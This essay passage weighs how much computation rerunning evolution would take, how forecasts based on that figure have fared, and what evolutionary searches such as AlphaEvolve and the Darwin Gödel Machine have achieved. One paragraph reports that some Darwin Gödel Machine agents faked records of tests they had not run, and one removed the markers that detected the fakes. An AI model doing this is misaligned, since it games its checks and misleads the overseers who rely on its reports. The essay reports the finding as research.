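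None of these runs produced an agent that could take on unrelated new tasks. Tierra's programs copied themselves, Avida's performed operations from a list, and POET's robots walked. Nobody tested the patterns in Hash Chemistry and Flow-Lenia on any task.

The closest thing to such an agent came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, rather than from evolution. AdA, a Google DeepMind system, trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, while a program kept selecting those from which it could learn most. It learned to solve many tasks it had never seen, some on the first attempt and others after a few tries. All of them took place in the same simulated world and came from a set of possible tasks that engineers had designed. According to Hughes and colleagues, new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They expect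 that such a system would need a richer world and a more capable agent to keep gaining abilities, because a larger network and more tasks both helped AdA generalise further.

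## Estimates of what it would cost to rerun evolution

The artificial worlds described so far used very little computation compared with natural evolution. That alone might explain why none of them produced general intelligence. Several people have therefore estimated how much computation would match natural evolution. Most of them multiply the number of nervous systems that have lived on Earth by the computation needed to simulate each one.

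### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which dominate animal life on land. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. They assumed that each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, giving 10²⁵. Human ancestors hardly affect the count. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, for a total of less than 10¹⁸.

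They then imagined a computer that gets through a billion years of evolution, longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. It has to run 10⁹ times faster than life, so it needs a speed of

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c FLOP/s,

where c is the number of operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one second.

| Neuron model | c | Speed needed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
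| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from its figures, but the lower end should be 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each simulated neuron could perform only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps the paper applied the discount for abstract models twice.

The correction supports the paper's conclusion. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by 10¹⁵, which would just about reach 10³¹ FLOP/s but fall short of 10³⁴ by a factor of a thousand.

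### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to estimate when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses six biological quantities, or "anchors", to guess how much computation the training would take. The largest is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

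Her typical ancestor was a nematode worm. About 10²¹ of them are alive at a time, and she allowed each one 10⁴ FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, come close to that, but for most of the period there were no people at all. Nervous systems go back about 600 million years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

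10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is a computing speed, so we must convert it to compare it with Cotra's total number of operations. A computer that runs at 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) performs 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at a time | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ (10²¹ worms with 302 each) |
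| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

The differences in the first two rows make Shulman and Bostrom's total about 100 times larger than Cotra's. The rest of the gap comes from the computation assumed per neuron, which at the top of their range multiplies the gap by a further 300 million.

Cotra's 33 FLOP/s is low compared with Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates, in which even the simplest spiking neuron takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations per simulated second. Using their figures would raise her total to between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁴. She wrote that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and gave it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She suspected that engineers could do better than nature, but did not lower her estimate, to compensate for things she had not counted, such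 as the chemistry inside early animals with very few neurons. In her final forecast she gave a weight of 10% to this anchor, a combined 80% to the five anchors that require less compute, and 10% to the possibility that none of the six would be enough.

### The world around the brains

Both totals cover only brains. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Sempere (2022) objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation also has to compute the world that supplies those stimuli. He did not know how detailed that world would have to be. His examples were Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a planet with an atmosphere as detailed as those in weather models.

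In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running either a game or a coarse atmosphere for a billion simulated years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total. But that covers only one game or one atmosphere, which all 10²¹ worms would have to share.

A reply to Sempere supposes a larger compute budget for the environment, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second, which would add 40% to the compute needed for the brains. Divided over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this gives each 10-by-10-metre plot 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, more than Minecraft needs. Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly, since animals and objects cross between plots. The budget also amounts to only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s for its surroundings, the total would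 rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

Others replied that very simple worlds might be enough if evolution ran in them for long enough. Cotra was inclined to agree. She noted that text and images take almost no computation to supply, and that a video game takes about as much as the network that plays it, so an environment like that would only double the total. However, nobody has shown that a simple world can produce intelligence, and evolution in the simple worlds of Tierra and Avida levelled off.

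At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated the compute needed to simulate evolution at the level of molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the estimate as the product of 10¹⁰ people, 10²⁸ atoms in each, a factor of 10⁶ for everything else on Earth, and 10¹⁶ seconds, at one operation per atom per second, which gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The factor of 10⁶ has no stated basis, and one operation per second is far too few. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so the simulation would need at least 10⁷⁵ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom thought it unlikely that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature.

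### Estimates from energy

The forecaster Ege Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer, which avoided the need to count animals. Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at 3 kelvin takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy allows some 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil cut this by 11 orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. This left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

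Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body. They assumed that a joule used by a human body yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, and estimated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess of 2 × 10³⁷.

The method as described does not give that bound. A body uses about 100 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, each joule supports 10¹³ FLOP. A billion years of sunlight, or 4 × 10³³ joules, would then yield 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10⁴⁰, the method would have to count only about one joule in two million. That may be a reasonable fraction for nervous systems, since plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight and animals eat only part of what plants make. But the bound then depends on a guess about biology and is no longer a physical limit.

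The roboticist Alan Winfield instead estimated how much energy the computers would use. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, reasoned as follows:

1. A simulated robot with a neural network the size of a *C. elegans* nervous system uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a real organism of about that size.
2. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so simulating something that complex could cost 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more.
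3. More complex creatures also need longer tests. He therefore put the cost of simulating and testing one human-scale candidate at about 10¹⁷ joules, or 0.1 exajoules.
4. He multiplied by a million to cover the population, the generations, other species that evolve alongside, and fresh starts after failed runs. This makes 100,000 exajoules.
5. The world used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the search would take all of humanity's energy for 186 years, which he rounded to 200.

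The figure of one million is the weakest assumption. Even a population of 100 over 1,000 generations would account for a tenth of it, leaving a factor of ten for all the other species and failed attempts. Winfield called the figure very optimistic. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. On the other hand, Winfield assumed a human-sized brain for every candidate, which the early ones would not need.

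The energy needed per candidate is also uncertain, but engineers can measure part of it, whereas no comparable measurement exists for the number of candidates. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. An H100, a common AI processor, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, so the data centre can perform about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to the age of 32. Simulating that would take 1.6 × 10¹² joules, about 60,000 times less than Winfield's figure. A million such lifetimes would take about as much energy as the world used in one day in 2010.

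### The distance from today's training runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Newer models may have used more, because developers often don't disclose the figure. By Cotra's estimate, all the animals on Earth together perform that much computation in 50 seconds.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 |
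|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guess | 2 × 10³⁷ | 11 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 14 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 15 |
| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | 18 |
| Cotra's brains, with 10¹¹ FLOP/s of surroundings per worm | 10⁴⁸ | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 25 |
| Molecular Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 33 |

Epoch AI also finds that the computation in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be about 20 years away, but the pace cannot last that long unless efficiency improves enormously. At the data centre's efficiency of 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as the world would use in 300 million years at its 2010 rate.

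Better chips could close much of this gap but not all of it. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Using Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a perfect conventional computer would still need between 50 and 500 years of the world's energy. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less. A rerun on Cotra's scale therefore depends on searching with far less computation than nature used.

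### What an engineer could save

Computers run on electricity, so engineers do not have to evolve the molecules that power a cell. Evolving those molecules was a large part of evolution's work, but skipping it does not lower any of the totals based on neurons, which only count evolution from the first nervous systems onward. Those totals could even be too low. Baum argued that some of the earlier work matters for AI, because the organisation of the genome is a valuable way to represent designs for an evolutionary search. Anyone who cannot copy that organisation would have to evolve it too.

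Selecting directly for intelligence should save more computation. In nature, a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring because its brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment it may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their niche can support, probably far larger than an efficient search would need. With 10⁹ worms instead of 10²¹, her total would fall by 12 orders of magnitude. But a smaller population produces fewer mutations in each generation, and nobody knows how many more generations it would need.

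Abstract tests could be much shorter than a life. Cutting a test from one year to one minute saves almost six orders of magnitude in computation, provided that a minute is long enough to reveal the better candidate. Some abilities may need longer tests. Cotra suspected that it could take months or years of simulated experience to tell which of two similar learners picks up new skills more efficiently, because natural selection acted on such differences over at least a generation.

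Cotra also considered a saving that comes close to artificial neurogenesis. Her genome anchor assumes that the amount of training depends on the size of the genome, about 750 million bytes, and not on the size of the brain it builds. Her example is a network a tenth the size of a mouse brain that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person can. She estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it in the ordinary way. If the size of the mouse genome set the cost instead, the figure would be

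10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5 × 10⁸ trials = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

about 75 times less. That would have cost under $3 million in 2020, and she counted it against the idea that nobody had yet built such a model. She also doubted that researchers could soon design a suitable encoding. Each number in it would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network, and gradient descent might not work well on it. She gave this anchor 10%.

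The largest known reduction in computation comes from gradient descent, which uses more information than a single fitness score. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at expert level, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra pointed out that this is less than one second of evolution's computation, so a method no more efficient than natural selection should have produced something like a primitive jellyfish. However, AlphaStar first learned from records of games between people, and language models learn from text that people wrote. A search from scratch would not have such data, because it comes from brains that have already evolved.

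Taking full advantage of gradient descent also means giving up on rerunning evolution, because an evolutionary search has to divide its computation among many models. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the best known way to turn a fixed amount of computation into ability is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs.

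Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the combined savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". If Cotra's total is reduced by 5 orders of magnitude, the search still needs nine orders of magnitude more compute than training Grok 4 did. If it is reduced by 10, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and if it is reduced by 25, a single H100 would finish the search in ten seconds. Nobody can narrow the range, because nobody has evolved anything close to general intelligence in software and measured the compute it took. Multiplying the individual savings together would also exaggerate the total, because they overlap. For instance, selecting directly for reasoning already requires some abstract test of reasoning.

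### When the estimate is a ceiling

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Many readers have treated the evolution anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that evolution produced general intelligence with that much computation. Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, argued that it may not be one. Computation helps only if the set of designs being searched includes a generally intelligent one and an algorithm can search the set efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set.

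Brains differ from the networks of 2020 in ways that could matter. In brains, signals run backwards as well as forwards, each part changes its state by more complicated rules, and the wiring changes during life. Lin also noted that a rerun would need simulated bodies to connect each brain to its world. The set of designs searched may be too narrow to include anything intelligent, in which case no amount of computation will help, or so broad that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not enough to find anything.

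Growth rules and gene-regulatory encodings are attempts to define such a set, but researchers have tested them only on small problems. Even with a suitable set, a single run might fail, since humans may owe their existence to luck. Erdil estimated the correction for this observation selection effect at six orders of magnitude at most, and possibly zero.

A commenter on Lin's review thought the disagreement came down to intuition. According to the commenter, Lin considered it about 50% likely that the brain depends on some design that such a search could not reach, while Cotra's estimate was 10% and the commenter's own was at most 5%.

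### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra combined her anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to reach a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judges that even the early 2040s now look late.

He traces most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at about 200% a year, or a factor of three. Combined with growth in the computation itself, this multiplied effective training computation by 10.7 each year, compared with 3.6 in Cotra's model. Over five years,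 that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase, compared with 600-fold in her model. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The evolution anchor had almost no effect on the forecast. According to Alexander, the forecast hardly changes if every anchor is removed except the one based on a human-brain-sized network that has to plan hours or days ahead. The forecast's record therefore can't show whether 10⁴¹ FLOP is the right estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution.

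## What the record of deployed AI shows

Over the past decade, researchers pursued several routes to general AI, and one went much further than the rest. As of December 2026, the most general systems are large neural networks that write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. People designed their architecture, and none of them grew from a simulated cell. Developers trained them with gradient descent, mostly on text, and then with reinforcement learning.

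### What these systems took from neuroscience

Several parts of deployed AI systems began as ideas about brains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the artificial neuron to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added connection strengths that change with training. The National Academies also trace the perceptron to the brain's architecture.

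Convolution, which applies one small filter at every position in an image, came from the visual cortex. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the cortex, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, names this layout as the source of the idea. It also traces temporal-difference learning, a foundation of reinforcement learning, to experiments on conditioning in animals. A program that learns this way computes the error

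δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the reward it expects from its present situation, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way and γ is a discount for delay. Suppose it expects 0.2 before a bell rings and 0.8 afterwards. With no food yet and no discount, δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program raises its earlier estimate. It thus learns from the bell without having to wait for the food.

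Other claims of influence are harder to confirm. MIT's Picower Institute reports that its research on replay, in which an animal's brain repeats the activity of a recent experience, directly influenced the design of learning algorithms. But in 1992, before the institute's best-known papers on replay, Long-Ji Lin had built programs that learned from stored experiences.

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, lacks the loops that earlier language networks used to pass information from one word to the next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed them in *Attention Is All You Need*, which made the design less like the brain, where loops are common. A network with loops has to read a training text word by word, while a transformer can process all the words at once, which suits graphics processors much better.

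The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) presents a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra. He finds that the link between neuroscience and AI is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, and much of what it takes in return is classical concepts. In his view, surprisingly little of the machinery of recent AI comes from neuroscience.

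Citations can understate or overstate neuroscience's influence on AI. Few people who use an artificial neuron cite McCulloch and Pitts, and a paper may mention the brain in its introduction but use nothing from neuroscience. Two commentators on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page think Duarte's approach gives neuroscience too little credit. One would trace the people who carried ideas between the fields, and the other points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience. An older analysis, *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), found that AI was relying less on psychology and cognitive science while industrial laboratories played a growing role.

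David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, watched neuroscience and AI diverge during almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), his interview with The Transmitter, covers the fields' common roots, their separate paths and where they might meet again. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that AI researchers may still have something to learn from neuroscience in the long term.

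The gap may exist partly because the fields work at different levels. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) observed that recent AI advances such as reinforcement learning resemble psychology or cognitive neuroscience, which describe functions fairly abstractly. Neuroscience was meanwhile moving towards detailed data on mechanisms, and the paper thought it unclear how AI researchers could best use that data.

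### Evolution and gradient descent on the same tasks

A few experiments have compared evolution directly with the winning methods. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method that later trained POET's walkers. It matched a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on most of the Atari video games they tried, but needed 3 to 10 times as much game experience. It was also easy to divide among many processors, and with 1,440 of them it trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

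Network size is a greater obstacle. Testing n random changes to a network with d weights measures the slope in only n of d directions, which on average captures about n/d of its squared length. For POET, which tested 512 changes to 2,804 weights, that fraction is about 18%. For a network with a billion weights, the same number of changes would capture about 0.00005%, whereas backpropagation computes the whole slope with a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

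This calculation is too pessimistic when only a few directions matter. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants at each step. On an arithmetic puzzle, this worked better than standard reinforcement learning. But gradient descent had already trained those models on text, so evolution only had to redirect abilities they mostly had already.

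Evolution has also designed layouts for networks that gradient descent then trained. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search on the same set of possible layouts. Evolution found good layouts sooner than reinforcement learning, though both reached similar accuracy in the end. People had chosen the building blocks, and each candidate network learned by gradient descent. Evolution therefore performed well as one component of deep learning, a much smaller role than researchers in the biological programmes intend for it.

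### Language models that propose the mutations

Since 2023, evolutionary search has returned in another form, with a language model in place of random mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, improves computer programs in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that gives each version one or more scores.
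2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive and puts it in a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The test runs the new program, starting with easy cases so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The archive stores promising versions, which can become parents in later rounds.

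The archive has to preserve variety as well as quality. It groups programs by their features and keeps good ones of each kind, so an unusual program can stay without beating the best one overall. It also maintains several separate populations that occasionally exchange members.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to the code of a programming agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, make edits and run commands. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its software, but the language model stays the same. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

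An agent with score a and c working offspring becomes a parent with probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c).

An agent that solves 50% of the problems and already has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The search therefore keeps returning to less-explored branches.

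| System | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, by a method that also works on larger matrices | 49 | 48 |
| AlphaEvolve | Most spheres known to fit around an equal one in 11 dimensions, all touching it | 592 | 593 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, real software problems | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, exercises in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

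The previous record of 49 scalar multiplications for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices had stood since 1969. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

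For the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving a method directly. The winning version took 15 successive mutations. Selection and gradient descent thus worked together at different levels, as evolution and learning do in animals.

Both groups tested whether the evolutionary part mattered. Novikov and colleagues got worse results on both problems they tested when they made the language model start from the original program every time, and also when only a small language model proposed the edits.

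Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could only modify the latest version. The score on SWE-bench then reached only 23%, barely above the starting point. In another test they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the modifications, and the score reached 39%. The archive therefore contributed more than self-modification did. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap between 23% and 50% is convincing and the one between 39% and 50% is less so. But a search without an archive is a weak baseline, because one poor change damages every later version. Always modifying the best agent so far would avoid that problem without keeping a variety of agents.

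Some evidence suggests that variety also helped. The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored worse than their parents, much as the Avida lineage that evolved the hardest operation included harmful mutations. Like Avida, both new systems are limited by their need for a test that a computer can run. Evolved programs can exploit such tests. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote fake records of tests they had not run. When Zhang and colleagues selected for agents that did this less, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the fakes.

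### Why these searches are cheap

Blind evolution finds useful changes by chance. Suppose an improvement needs one particular edit of 20 characters, each chosen from 100 possibilities. A random edit would be right on average once in 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ tries. A language model writes in chunks of a few characters. If the edit takes six chunks and the model has a 20% chance of getting each right, it succeeds on average once in 5⁶ = 15,625 tries. The gap is smaller in real searches, because many edits can help and evolution can build some of them in useful steps. Still, few of the model's trials are wasted on text that isn't a valid program.

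AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals per problem, while FunSearch, a 2023 predecessor with a weaker language model, needed millions. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench lasted 80 rounds and cost about $22,000. These figures exclude the cost of training the language models, which supply the search with knowledge from centuries of mathematics and decades of code.

The success of these loops is good evidence for selection, archives and intermediate steps as search methods, but little evidence about genomes or growth. AlphaEvolve's programs are written out in full, without anything like cell division, and their mutations come from a network trained by gradient descent. Its results fit the earlier finding that ordinary programs can be highly evolvable without gene regulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the biological programmes because it partly carries out the AI-generating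 algorithms of Jeff Clune, one of its designers. Even so, it improves the software around an existing general system.

### A society of language-model agents

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gives its agents no explicit task. They are language models that live on a grid, where they have to gather energy to survive. Each has a limited lifespan and a fixed set of personality traits. Agents can write texts, called artifacts, that remain on the grid after their authors die. One agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, wrote: "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Agents can also talk, trade energy and reproduce.

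The researchers think earlier artificial worlds stalled because they gave their inhabitants too little to build on. A text can hold a rule, a map or a plan that later agents can revise. Since the models' weights never change, any lasting gain has to come from the surroundings, and here most of it comes from these texts. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records of each run and describes what happened without affecting it.

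The researchers found cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government and families of artifacts that branched as agents built on earlier ones. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers could trace the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation. They also report that lasting artifacts supported more complex behaviour.

That goes well beyond anything that evolved in Tierra. However, the agents' models were trained on text about governments, contracts and shared records, so an attempt at government on the grid may be recall. The observer is also a language model and may be quick to interpret ambiguous behaviour as a human institution. Tierra's parasites are better evidence of invention because nothing in the ancestor program described a parasite. *TerraLingua* supports the claim that a culture can accumulate once its members have language, but it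 doesn't show how a population without language would reach that point.

### An unequal race

Deployed AI is evidence that one route worked, but not that the others would have failed, because they never had comparable resources. If each processor core performed 10¹⁰ operations a second, a full POET run used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training Grok 4 used more than 200 million times as much. Networks grown from one cell have been smaller still.

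Hardware also favoured some ideas over others. Sara Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a method can win because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better in general. Graphics processors multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, which is most of what a transformer does. They are poorly suited to simulating embryos, whose cells divide at different times and form connections irregularly. Success then attracts money and engineers to improve the hardware and software for the same method. In *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, van Trijp warns that today's dominant approaches crowd out alternatives, although seemingly abandoned ideas have often opened new possibilities.

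Anyone who judged approaches to computer vision by their results in 2010 would have underrated neural networks. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using convolutional networks to read handwritten postal codes. Most computer vision researchers still preferred other methods until 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

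The comparison with LeCun's networks gives the biological programmes only limited support, because his networks were already useful at a small scale, and banks used their successors to read cheques in the 1990s. Networks grown from one cell have yet to beat fixed ones of equal size and training, even on small tasks where computing power is no obstacle. Evolution has a better small-scale record, but mostly when combined with gradient descent. Given the unequal funding, the biological route should not be called impossible, but there is little reason to expect that more money alone would make it competitive.

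### Whether faster research would help

AI could reduce some of this disadvantage. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reports that advances in AI have already given neuroscientists better atlases, tools and models, though they worry about unstable funding. For example, PATHFINDER speeds up the correction of neuron tracings. Coding agents could also build the fair comparisons that the experiments on growth and gene regulation lacked. Many of these comparisons need little computing power and mainly require someone to write and check the code.

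Measurements of living animals will speed up less. An AI system can plan an experiment and analyse the recordings, but it cannot make a mouse develop faster or give an electrode access to every neuron. A model can also predict the data without explaining them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. An engineer who wants growth rules needs that understanding, or at least a model whose parts correspond to something in the embryo.

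A loop like AlphaEvolve's could search for growth rules directly, with a language model proposing changes to a simulated genome. It would need a test that rewards progress towards general intelligence, which no biological programme has. The same tools speed up work on transformers, where automatic tests are plentiful and a 1% cut in training time saves a lot of money. Faster research may therefore help the biological programmes but still leave them further behind transformers.

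## Whether to copy function or mechanism

Transformers use a few ideas from brains and omit nearly all other biology, yet they are very capable. Their success doesn't show whether an omitted mechanism would have produced something better. Anyone who still wants to learn from brains has to decide how closely to copy them.

### Three levels of description

The British neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for this choice in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought that a full account of an information-processing system covers what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical form. His example was a cash register, which computes sums because a shopper's total should not depend on the order of the goods. Its procedure may be to add decimal digits and carry, or to work in binary, and its parts may be gears or transistors.

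The functionalist level corresponds to Marr's first two questions and the materialist level to his third. Growth complicates this because it has its own three levels. Its function is to turn a short description into a wired network, its procedure is for cells to divide and follow gradients, and its physical form is proteins and membranes. An engineer can copy a brain's growth at one level and its thinking at another. *MorphoNAS*, for example, imitates an embryo's procedure but produces a network of simple artificial neurons.

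| Programme | What it copies | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | Ion channels, branches and synapses of cortical cells | Physical form |
| Fly connectome model | Measured wiring between very simple neurons | Physical form of the wiring, but not of the cells |
| Astor and Adami, *MorphoNAS* | Cells that divide and follow chemical gradients | Procedure of growth |
| HyperNEAT, genomic bottleneck | Large, regular networks from a short genome | What growth achieves |
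| AlphaEvolve | Variation and selection | Procedure of evolution |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learning from errors in prediction | Procedure of learning |
| Transformers | Little beyond simple neurons with adjustable connections | Procedure, in small part |

Even Blue Brain's software only described the brain's physical form. A simulated ion channel is a set of numbers in a processor, and no ions pass through it. Chips with electronic neurons, or living neurons in a dish, copy the mechanism more literally. This difference matters for energy use and perhaps for consciousness.

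### The case for copying function

The philosophical basis for copying function is multiple realisability. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes this as the thesis that systems with different physical architectures can have the same kinds of mental capacity. Animals give it some support, since crows solve problems without the six-layered cortex of mammals and octopuses have most of their neurons in their arms. But these animals all think with neurons, so they show only that the arrangement of neurons can vary. The evidence that the material can also vary comes from deployed AI, and it covers only the abilities that AI has.

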